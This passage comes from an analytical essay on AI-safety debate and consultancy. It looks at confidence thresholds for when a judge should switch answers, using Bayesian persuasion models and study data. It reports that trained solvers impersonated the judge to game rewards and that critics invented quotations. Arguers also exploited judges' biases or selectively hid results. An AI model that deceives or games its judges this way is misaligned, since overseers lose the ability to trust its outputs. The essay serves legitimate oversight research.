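With better evidence, the same required L allows more corrections. At 90% prior accuracy and a separation of 3, the rule "switch when L exceeds 9" fixes 78% of errors and raises accuracy to 96.6%. With an AUROC of 0.70, the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues report, the same rule fixes about 0.5% of errors, so the best rule barely differs from never switching. Most corrections lost at high prior accuracy are lost because the evidence is weak, and lowering the threshold to recover them would cause more wrong switches.

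### What a disagreement already shows

In this example, the arguer opposes the judge on every question, so the opposition itself carries no information. A challenger that works out its own answer will sometimes agree, which makes a disagreement informative. Suppose the challenger is right with probability p, and its errors are independent of the judge's. The judge is right and the challenger wrong on a share a(1−p) of questions, and the reverse happens on a share (1−a)p. When they disagree, then:

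odds that the prior answer is right, relative to the challenger's = a(1−p)/((1−a)p)

Suppose a judge with 80% prior accuracy disagrees with a challenger. If the challenger is right half the time, the odds that the judge's prior answer is right rather than the challenger's are 0.40/0.10, or 4, the same as before the challenger spoke. This is the case in a consultancy where the experimenters assign the wrong answer half the time. If the challenger is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. On a yes/no question, the prior answer then has a 31% chance of being right, even though the judge is right on 80% of all questions.

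These odds replace a/(1−a) in the likelihood-ratio rule, so with the 90% challenger the judge should switch by default. The judge should keep the prior answer only if L is below 0.44, meaning that arguments of this kind are more than twice as common for wrong answers as for right ones. L must measure only what the argument adds to the fact that the challenger disagrees. Otherwise, the judge could count the challenger's accuracy twice, once in the odds and again when judging how expert its argument sounds.

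When wrongly switching and wrongly staying are equally bad and there is no argument to weigh, switching is the better choice whenever the challenger is more accurate than the judge. Almog (2025) proves a version of this in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, for workers who label images and then see an AI system's recommendation. The best policy is to switch whenever the worker's confidence in their own label is no higher than the AI system's probability of being right, and moving the cut-off in either direction lowers accuracy. The best threshold on prior confidence therefore depends entirely on the challenger's accuracy.

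The formula assumes independent errors, which is often unrealistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that estimates based on this assumption fail when models share errors. With the 80% judge and the 90% challenger, independence implies that both are wrong on 2% of questions. If both are actually wrong on 6%, the challenger alone is wrong on 4% and the judge alone on 14%, so the odds on the prior answer fall from 0.44 to 0.29. With the 50% challenger, if the rate of joint errors rises from 10% to 16%, the odds rise from 4 to 8.5. In both examples, a disagreement favours the more accurate side more than the formula suggests. On a yes/no question, though, a shared error produces no disagreement, so a switching rule cannot correct it.

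Shared errors also distort estimates of p. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested AI models as graders of other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models. A judge who estimates a stronger challenger's accuracy this way will set p too low and resist too many of its corrections. Counting how often each side was right in past disagreements with known answers is safer, because it gives the odds directly without assuming that errors are independent.

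### Li and Steyvers' switch point

A challenger may also report how confident it is, and the judge can use that report as evidence. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, work out how confident an AI system must be before a person should adopt its answer. They assume that its confidence, on a log-odds scale, follows one bell curve when it is right and another when it is wrong. The person should switch when the reported confidence reaches:

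c* = sigmoid( σ²[logit(c_h) − logit(θ)] / (μ₁ − μ₀) + (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 )

The terms are as follows:

- c_h is the person's confidence in their own answer, which the model assumes is perfectly calibrated.
- θ is the AI system's overall accuracy.
- μ₁ and μ₀ are the centres of its confidence curves when it is right and when it is wrong, and σ is their common spread.
- The logit turns a probability into log-odds, ln(x/(1−x)), and the sigmoid turns log-odds back into a probability.

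The last part, (μ₁+μ₀)/2, is the midpoint between the two curves. If the person and the AI system are equally accurate, the part with the logits is zero and the switch point lies at this midpoint. The switch point moves up if the person is more accurate and down if the AI system is more accurate. How far it moves depends on σ²/(μ₁−μ₀), so a person's own confidence matters less when the AI system's confidence clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

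For example, take an AI system with 70% accuracy, μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 1.5 and σ = 1. A person who is 60% sure of their answer should switch when the system's reported confidence is above 61%, and a person who is 90% sure should switch only when it is above 84%. When the system reports 84%, it is right 90% of the time, so the second person is equally likely to be right whether or not they switch. The formula therefore corrects for the system's miscalibration, but only if the person knows how its reported confidence relates to its accuracy.

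In a study of 110 online participants, Li and Steyvers tested how much this separation matters. On each of 100 trials, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots, chose the most common of four colours and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could revise both their answer and their rating. The correct answer appeared at the end of each trial. Each participant worked with one of five assistants that differed in accuracy or in the AUROC of their confidence.

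The last column below is calculated from Li and Steyvers' formula for the accuracy of the best policy, using each group's average accuracy before advice. The calculation assumes that every participant was equally sure on every trial.

| Assistant's accuracy | AUROC of its confidence | Participants before advice | Participants after advice | Best policy at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
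| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the four assistants with 66% accuracy, those with better discrimination led to higher final accuracy. An assistant with 55% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.99 helped people more than three of them, which had AUROCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. Its low accuracy did little harm because people could see which of its answers to ignore.

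Participants came close to the calculated figures, but this doesn't show that they used the best switch point. Their own confidence varied between trials, and a person who used that variation well could do better than the constant-confidence figure. The conditions were also favourable, because participants could learn from 100 correct answers how reliable the assistant's confidence was, and the assistant gave them a number without trying to persuade them. A debater or consultant may express high confidence whichever side it is on.

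### When accuracy varies between questions

A system's average accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy on a single question. Almog told workers that the AI system was right 85% of the time but might miss images that look easy to people. A worker who is 80% sure of a label should switch if the 85% applies to that image. If the system were right only 70% of the time on such images, the worker should keep their label, because the odds would favour that label by 1.7 to 1.

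The same problem arises with the judge's own accuracy. If a judge who was 70% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another used the average of 75% for both, Yang and Yeung's 75% source would produce a tie each time. Either always switching or always keeping the answer in a tie would then get one of the two decisions wrong.

The normal-evidence example shows roughly how much accuracy is lost by using a single threshold. Suppose a judge has 60% prior accuracy on half the questions and 90% on the other half, for an average of 75%. If the judge uses the best threshold for each half (1.5 and 9), final accuracy is 84.7%. The best single threshold, 3, gives 82.5%. It is too strict for the harder half and too lenient for the easier half, where accuracy falls from 90% to 88.9%. On the easier half, the judge would do better never to switch than to use this threshold, even though it raises accuracy overall.

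Li and Steyvers extend their model to people whose confidence varies, so that the threshold depends on the person's confidence on each question. This helps only if confidence tracks accuracy. Suppose the judge is 75% accurate on every question but reports 60% confidence on half of them and 90% on the rest, at random. Setting the threshold by these reports would give 80.3% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for a single threshold. Trusting meaningless confidence therefore lowers this judge's accuracy by about 2.2 points, the same loss as from ignoring meaningful confidence in the previous case.

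## What changes when the arguer knows the threshold

An arguer who knows the judge's confidence threshold can adjust its arguments to it, but the usual tradeoff between wrong switches and lost corrections depends on the arguments staying the same. If the judge switches at 50% confidence, the arguer can stop looking once it finds a case that reaches 50%. Requiring 80% gives the arguer a reason to find a better case, so a threshold can improve the evidence as well as filter it.

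### The Bayesian persuasion model

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse this problem in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run) and must report its full result. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose and applies Bayes' theorem correctly.

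The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent, so without an investigation she always acquits. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then leaves the judge exactly 50% sure of guilt, which is just enough to convict, because in this model she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants.

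The same model describes a switching rule if acquitting means keeping the prior answer and convicting means switching. Let m be the probability that the rival answer is right, and t the judge's threshold on final confidence, with t above m. The arguer makes a convincing case whenever the rival answer is right, and in a share x of the cases where it is wrong. After a convincing case, the judge's confidence in the rival answer is m/(m + (1−m)x). The arguer wants x as large as possible, so it lets this confidence fall to exactly t:

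x = m(1−t)/((1−m)t)

This x is the wrong-switch rate. The correction rate is 100%, and final accuracy is 1 − m(1−t)/t. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions with m = 0.3, so 700 prior answers are right and 300 are wrong.

| Threshold | Corrections | Wrong switches | Wrong-switch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 300 | 42.9% | 70.0% |
| 60% | 300 | 200 | 28.6% | 80.0% |
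| 80% | 300 | 75 | 10.7% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 300 | 33 | 4.8% | 96.7% |

At a 50% threshold, the judge gains nothing over the prior answers, because the arguer tunes its case so that whenever she switches, staying would have been just as good. That threshold would be best if the arguer didn't adapt to it. Raising the threshold to 80% prevents 225 wrong switches and loses no corrections. If the arguer kept making convincing cases for 300 wrong answers, the judge would be only 50% sure after each case and would never switch, so the arguer has to give up most of the false cases to persuade her of the true ones.

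All of this improvement comes from how the arguer responds to the threshold. If a researcher recorded the arguments made to the 50% judge and then applied an 80% threshold to them, none would pass. The threshold would block all 300 corrections along with the 300 wrong switches, and accuracy would stay at 70%. A test on old transcripts therefore can't detect the benefit of a threshold that the arguer knew about in advance.

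In a laboratory experiment reported in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021), participants reacted to commitment broadly as the theory predicts. When the receiver needed stronger evidence, senders generally chose more informative strategies, but a smaller group chose strategies too weak to persuade a rational receiver.

### An arguer who can hide results

The prosecutor in the model can't conceal an unfavourable result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give real cases that come close to this: American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and researchers must register a clinical trial in advance if they want a major medical journal to consider it. An AI system that tries many lines of argument in private and presents the best one has made no commitment to disclose the others.

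If the arguer can also invent claims that the judge can't check, it will say whatever is most persuasive, whether the rival answer is right or wrong. A judge who understands this learns nothing from the argument, so she never switches and misses every correction.

Hiding results matters less when the judge can check what she is shown and knows what the arguer may be hiding. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) constructs equilibria in which an arguer runs several copies of the same experiment and discloses only the most favourable result. The judge allows for this selection, yet the arguer still does as well as the prosecutor who had to report everything. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025) find that an arguer who can secretly run extra experiments may do worse than one who can't, because the judge doesn't know how many were run. Their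 result requires that the arguer could gain from showing more after the best first experiment. The prosecutor couldn't, because by then the judge is either convinced or certain of innocence.

Hidden tests do much more harm to a judge who doesn't allow for them. With the test that suits an 80% threshold, every true case passes and so do 10.7% of false cases. Suppose the arguer secretly runs this test up to five times, with independent errors, and reports only a pass. Then 43% of false cases pass at least once. The judge thinks she has an 80% chance of being right when she switches, but she is right only half the time, and her accuracy falls back to about 70%.

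Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that if the judge reads the evidence correctly, no other form of communication would let the arguer gain more than it does in their model. The judge's average confidence must equal m, so it can reach t in at most m/t of cases. With m = 0.3 and t = 0.8, she switches on at most 37.5% of questions and is wrong on at most a fifth of those, whatever the arguer does. The threshold gives no similar guarantee about corrections, which depend on the arguer having good evidence and choosing to show it.

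### A judge who misreads the evidence

Real judges respond to presentation as well as evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read an AI-written debate about a detective story and pick the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length to try to exploit a bias. The side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing an innocent suspect used these techniques equally often. On average, the techniques moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

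The experiment was too small to show an effect for any one technique. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so the average doesn't apply to jargon or long speeches in general. The average is more relevant to an arguer that tests its arguments on AI judges before using them on people.

The persuasion model can be used to calculate how much a judge can overestimate evidence at a given threshold before she does worse than her prior answers. Suppose the arguer's style makes evidence seem k times as strong as it is, so that the judge multiplies the true likelihood ratio by k. The arguer can then win k times as many false cases, until it wins them all. At an 80% threshold, k = 2 raises the wrong switches from 75 to 150 and lowers accuracy to 85%. At k = 4, accuracy falls to 70%, the same as that of her prior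 answers. At a 50% threshold, any overestimate takes her below 70%, and k = 2 leads to 600 wrong switches and 40% accuracy.

In general, the judge does better than never switching as long as k is below t/(1−t), which is 4 at a threshold of 80% and 9 at 90%.

A judge can also stop checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested untrained AI debaters on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. In two of the five model pairings, debate had no effect, and the judges' rate of verification fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined. A confidence threshold won't help a judge whose confidence comes from summarising what a critic said.

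### Keeping to a strict threshold

The 80% threshold works only if the arguer believes the judge will stick to it. Suppose the arguer's evidence leaves the judge 60% sure of the rival answer. If both errors are equally bad, she should switch, because the argument is over and refusing can't get her better evidence. An arguer who expects her to give in will offer only enough evidence to make her 50% sure, and her accuracy will fall back to 70%. She needs something that commits her to the threshold before the argument starts, such as a program that enforces it or an institution that reviews her decisions.

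Penalizing the judge for switching works less well than having a program enforce a threshold. In *Resisting persuasion*, Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris study a judge who commits to a penalty for choosing the arguer's preferred option. They argue that a fixed penalty can't leave her better off, although a random one can. In the worked example, if a correct answer is worth 1 point, a fixed penalty of 0.6 points for switching makes the judge wait until she is 80% sure. Her accuracy rises to 92.5%, but she incurs the penalty on 37.5% of questions, losing an average of 0.225 points per question. That leaves her with 0.70 points per question, exactly what she would get by never switching. A program that enforces the threshold has the same effect on the arguer without penalizing the judge.

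### When true claims have only weak evidence

So far we have assumed that the arguer can prove every true claim. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the model also covers an arguer with weaker evidence, if we treat the best evidence it could produce as the thing the judge is trying to learn. The arguer then chooses how much of that evidence to reveal.

Suppose the rival answer is right on 300 questions and wrong on 700. Of the 300 right answers, 120 can be proven conclusively and 180 have only suggestive evidence. Of the 700 wrong ones, 90 also have suggestive evidence and 610 have no support. A rival answer with only suggestive evidence is therefore 67% likely to be right. The arguer can still get some of these cases past a threshold above that by presenting them in the same form as the proven ones, so that the judge can't tell them apart. The table shows the arguer's best strategy at each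 threshold.

| Threshold | Corrections | Lost corrections | Wrong switches | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 0 | 300 | 70.0% |
| 77% | 300 | 0 | 90 | 91.0% |
| 80% | 240 | 60 | 60 | 88.0% |
| 90% | 154 | 146 | 17 | 83.7% |
| 100% | 120 | 180 | 0 | 82.0% |

As before, a stricter threshold blocks no corrections up to about 77%. Beyond that, the arguer has no better evidence to offer for many true claims, so a stricter threshold again blocks corrections as well as wrong switches. Raising it from 77% to 80% prevents 30 wrong switches but blocks 60 corrections.

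If no claim has conclusive proof, a slightly higher threshold can cause a sudden loss of accuracy. Suppose the best test the arguer can run favours the rival answer in 90% of cases where that answer is true and 30% of cases where it is false. A favourable result makes the judge 56% sure that the rival answer is true. With a threshold of exactly that level, she reaches 76% accuracy, but with any higher threshold she never switches and her accuracy stays at 70%.

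The best threshold under this model therefore depends on how strong the evidence for true claims can be, and an overseer may not know this. Tadepalli, an economist who has applied the persuasion model to AI, expects that even listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. An overseer could instead try several thresholds on questions with known answers, provided the arguer has time to adapt to each one. A sharp drop in corrections would suggest that the threshold is too high for honest evidence to reach.

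### What trained debaters do

AI developers can train an arguer against a particular judge, which gives it many chances to learn what that judge accepts. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) does this within the persuasion model, holding one language model fixed as the receiver and training another by reinforcement learning. The reward is based on how much the trained model improves on the result it would get from the receiver's prior belief alone. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains senders against a mixture of receivers that depart from Bayes' theorem in different ways. For all three models tested, these senders persuaded almost every type of receiver better than senders trained only on Bayesian receivers. Varying the judge's habits during training may therefore make an arguer more persuasive without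 making it more honest.

Training models to debate can make the judge more accurate, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports. The most detailed recent test is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution and received the remaining share.

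Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or the critic, and the judge's written assessments had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500. Impersonating the judge provides no evidence about mathematics, which suggests that the judge was misreading the evidence. High acceptance alone wouldn't prove this, since the rational judge in the persuasion model also convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

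With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. In early runs without a word limit, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They used limits of 50 to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

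They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Instructions had little influence on the critic. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack them because its reward depended on the solver losing.

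Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar project in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In that project's longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn. A judge who accepted a correct solution and then rejected it would have switched wrongly. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, which shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. That work proposes diverse juries as a possible remedy.

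None of these debate-training experiments appears to test a switching threshold. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge gives no prior answer for a threshold to protect, and the debater's reward increases with every extra vote. A direct test would train separate debaters against judges with different thresholds, then compare wrong switches and corrections once each debater had adapted to its judge.

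Such a test might not reproduce the model's result even where strong evidence exists. The arguer in the model finds its best strategy immediately, while a trained arguer has to find it by trial and error. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it learned slowly, although the same model learned to classify the solutions well when rewarded directly for doing so. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy, or that the judge changed its first assessment too rarely. A very strict threshold could also slow learning, because an arguer that almost never wins gets little reward from which to learn that better evidence would work.

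## Debate and consultancy experiments that recorded the judge's first answer

Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both asked people for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the argument. The percentages they report are detailed enough to calculate how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Those from the COVID-19 study can also be used to estimate what a confidence threshold would have done.

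### One consultant

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Both groups judged whether claims were true or false, such as the claim that pregnant women with the virus are at greater risk of severe illness. In 448 consultancy sessions, GPT-4o argued for its assigned answer over three rounds and replied to the judge's questions. It could cite from a pool of sources that included misinformation, and the judges had no access to the sources themselves. Its instructions included the words "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

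| Consultant's position | Judge began right | Wrong switches | Judge began wrong | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the judge's answer | 140 | 71 | 83 | 62 |
| Supported the judge's answer | 135 | 14 | 90 | 17 |
| All sessions | 275 | 85 | 173 | 79 |

When the consultant opposed a correct first answer, the judge kept it only 49.3% of the time. When the consultant opposed a wrong one, the judge corrected it 74.7% of the time. If the judges had never switched in these 223 sessions, they would have kept about 71 more correct answers and missed about 62 corrections, so accuracy would have been 62.8% instead of 58.7%. The judges abandoned wrong answers at 1.5 times the rate of correct ones, slightly below the 1.7 needed for switching to break even.

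This small advantage for never switching depends on the consultant being wrong about half the time. If the consultant had been right more than 52% of the time and the judges had kept the same rates, its opposition would have led them to correct more answers than they spoiled. These sessions therefore don't give a developer a reason to ignore an AI adviser they expect to be right 80% of the time.

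People also changed 31 answers that the consultant was defending, and 17 of those changes were corrections. Perhaps a weak defence made them doubt the answer. A rule that blocks every change would also block these corrections, so its net gain over all 448 sessions would be 6 answers, compared with 9 if it applied only when the consultant disagreed.

When opposed, judges with mainstream views made 46 wrong switches and 31 corrections, while sceptics made 25 and 31. If no judge had switched when opposed, the mainstream group would have had 15 more correct answers and the sceptics 6 fewer. In these sessions, 59.8% of the sceptics' first answers were right, compared with 65.5% for the mainstream group, so the sceptics weren't better informed at the start. They were less likely to be argued out of a correct answer, but about as likely to be argued out of a wrong one. Each group had so few sessions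 that this difference is a poor basis for giving them different rules.

### Adding an opponent

In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, so one of them always defended the judge's first answer. Across 448 sessions, the judge's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. The judge switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 43 sessions and corrected a wrong answer in 74.

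Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison on less familiar subjects. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and "mirror" molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement in consultancy and for both in debate. The study had 507 human judges across five experiments, and more than 75,000 decisions by AI judges. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy, so they couldn't learn from earlier sessions how much to trust the arguer.

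About half the participants held a false general belief about their topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The false statements were also designed to sound plausible. As a result, only 41.3% of the first answers in the main debate group were right, which is worse than guessing. After debate, 57.6% were right, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028). Accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

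The counts behind these percentages show the same pattern in both studies.

| Study and protocol | Wrong switches | Corrections | Selectivity | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (30.9%) | 79 of 173 (45.7%) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15.2%) | 74 of 165 (44.8%) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (43.9%) | 16 of 39 (41.0%) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
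| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (10.5%) | 19 of 54 (35.2%) | 3.3 | 0.7 |

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because fewer people abandoned correct answers. The correction rate was about the same under both protocols in the COVID-19 study and slightly lower under debate in the other. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one made up 52% of all changes under consultancy and 37% under debate in the COVID-19 study, and 53% and 17% in the other.

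An opponent therefore has some of the effect people want from a switching rule, probably because it gives the judge reasons to keep the first answer. A judge facing a lone consultant has to think of those reasons unaided. Two AI models rated the persuasion strategies in the COVID-19 sessions and found conflicting evidence in about 67% of debates and 43% to 56% of consultancies.

Consultants arguing for the correct answer corrected 74.7% of the judges' wrong answers, while debate corrected 44.8%. Debate and consultancy have similar overall rates in the table because the consultant defended the judge's wrong answer in about half the relevant sessions, and those judges seldom changed their minds.

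Random assignment of one pool of judges to debate or consultancy would have made both comparisons cleaner. Rahman and colleagues held the debates after the consultancies and chose 51 of the original 68 people to take part, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection may therefore explain part of debate's advantage. The study by Carro and colleagues avoids the practice effect, but its human judges changed only 23 answers in the debate group and 34 in the consultancy group. No domain experts checked the study's statements.

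### AI judges, with and without a false belief

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as a judge, using the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. When the debaters knew the profile, these AI judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people. Those figures don't separate switches to a wrong answer from corrections.

Carro and colleagues recorded the first answers of their AI judges. The table gives results for five models that judged debates without instructions about what to believe. A positive number in the last column means that the model would have given more correct answers if it had never switched.

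| Judge | Prior accuracy | Wrong switches | Corrections | Effect of never switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 17 of 162 | 5 of 28 | +12 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 11 of 171 | 8 of 27 | +3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 11 of 180 | 10 of 16 | +1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 0 of 184 | 6 of 14 | −6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 2 of 168 | 13 of 30 | −11 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 started with almost the same accuracy and read debates on the same 100 pairs of statements, but never switching answers would have helped Claude and harmed GPT-5.2. Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and Claude's loss fell just short (p = 0.068). Even so, initial accuracy clearly isn't enough to choose a rule for an AI judge. GPT-5.2 almost never abandoned a correct answer, so a rule that protected its first answers would have prevented very few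 mistakes.

Three small open models all lost accuracy after debate, though the loss was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Speech order heavily influenced the models. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's confidence stayed above 93 in every condition, so a threshold on its confidence could hardly have separated good changes from bad ones.

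One-sided explanation seems to be a particular problem for weaker judges. Elasky and colleagues read transcripts from their experiments and found that less capable models falsely agreed with a consultant much more often when it kept explaining its solution than when they saw only the solution.

Because most of the larger models already answered correctly, Carro and colleagues also created judges that would start out wrong. A system prompt gave each judge a true or a false general belief about the topic, and further instructions allowed it to revise that belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Claude Sonnet 4's first answers were right about 91% of the time when it was given a true belief and about 13% of the time when it was given a false one.

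| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Protocol | Wrong switches | Corrections | Effect of never switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Consultancy | 41 of 184 | 7 of 16 | +34 |
| True | Debate | 8 of 181 | 12 of 17 | −4 |
| False | Consultancy | 16 of 22 | 36 of 178 | −20 |
| False | Debate | 23 of 26 | 13 of 172 | +10 |

A single consultant pulled Claude, the judge, towards whichever side the consultant argued. This hurt Claude when it was usually right and helped when it was usually wrong. In a debate, Claude saw an argument for each side and tended to accept the one that agreed with its prompt. When the prompt gave it a false belief, Claude abandoned 23 of the 26 answers it had first got right.

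The pattern was even stronger in GPT-5.2, which corrected 26 of 27 wrong answers and abandoned none of its 171 correct ones when given a true belief. Given a false belief, it corrected 6 of 165 wrong answers and abandoned 28 of 33 correct ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected more of its wrong answers under a false belief, 40 of 191. Unlike a person with a sincere mistaken belief, these judges were following a prompt that told them both to speak from a belief and to give it up for good reasons, so their resistance to correction may come partly from following instructions.

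Some judges then joined panels, where they discussed the debate for three rounds before answering again. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority after the debate changed its answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed their answers in 53.8% of cases.

Minority judges with the true belief gave way more often than those with the false belief (29.3% against 21.1%), although they were slightly more confident (81.5 against 78.7). The difference in how often they gave way wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.22), and it was reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1% of minority judges with the true belief gave way, compared with 27.8% of those with the false belief. Identical copies may therefore be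 susceptible to the same wrong arguments, but the results don't show that correct minorities generally give way more easily.

Confidence would have been a poor guide to which judges should keep their answers. For judges with a true belief, the AUROC of confidence after the debate was between 0.83 and 0.89, so high confidence usually meant a correct answer. For judges with a false belief, it was between 0.10 and 0.37, far below chance. These judges were more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones, so a confidence threshold would have been more likely to preserve the wrong answers. With other factors held constant, confidence was 10.0 points higher when the answer agreed with the prompted belief, but only 3.5 points higher when it was correct.

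### Confidence after the argument

People's confidence was more informative, but it rose whether or not their accuracy improved. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 after consultancy, although accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58.2 to 67.9, and produced more correct answers. A rule that accepts new answers when confidence is above 70 could therefore let through more changes after consultancy, the less trustworthy protocol.

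The COVID-19 study had similar results. Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. A judge who always says 50% gets 0.25, so people's confidence ratings after talking to a consultant were less accurate than if they had answered 50% every time.

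After debate, a high confidence rating did give some indication that the judge was right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that met a confidence cut-off of 85, which were 27.6% of the total, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. Accuracy was already 74.0% at a cut-off of 75.

A cut-off that works well for discarding judgments can fail as a rule for deciding when a judge's answer should change. The figures above imply that about 56% of the judgments below 85 were correct. Before the debate, accuracy in these groups was between 41% and 52%. If the judges below the cut-off had started at a similar level, restoring their first answers would have lowered their accuracy, even though their new answers were less reliable than those above the cut-off.

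### A 70% threshold on prior confidence

The threshold can also be applied to the judge's confidence before the argument, when the arguer has had no chance to raise it. Rahman and colleagues divided their sessions by the judge's initial confidence into low (0–40), moderate (40–70) and strong (70–100) bands. For each band, they reported final accuracy, the wrong-switch rate and the correction rate. These figures are enough to estimate the effect of a rule that judges keep their answer if they were initially at least 70% confident.

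If F is final accuracy, then:

F = a(1−h) + (1−a)b

Solving for prior accuracy gives:

a = (F − b)/(1 − h − b)

After consultancy, the strongly confident judges were 63.4% accurate. They had switched away from 26.7% of their correct first answers and corrected 41.9% of their wrong ones, so their prior accuracy was (0.634 − 0.419)/(1 − 0.267 − 0.419), or about 68.5%. After debate, they were 70.7% accurate, having switched away from 13.1% of their correct first answers and corrected 33.3% of their wrong ones, which gives a prior accuracy of about 69.8%.

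The rule would have left these judges at their prior accuracy, which was about 5 points higher than their final accuracy under consultancy and about 1 point lower under debate. Rounding in the published figures makes little difference, since whole-number counts can reproduce all of them. By those counts, the rule would have blocked 43 wrong switches and 31 corrections in 235 consultancy sessions, and 21 wrong switches and 23 corrections in 229 debate sessions.

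The same counts allow an estimate for other thresholds, this time over all 448 sessions of each protocol.

| Rule | Correct after consultancy | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Switch freely | 269 (60.0%) | 314 (70.1%) |
| Keep the answer if confidence was at least 70 | 281 (62.7%) | 312 (69.6%) |
| Keep the answer if confidence was at least 40 | 279 (62.3%) | 295 (65.8%) |
| Never switch | 275 (61.4%) | 283 (63.2%) |

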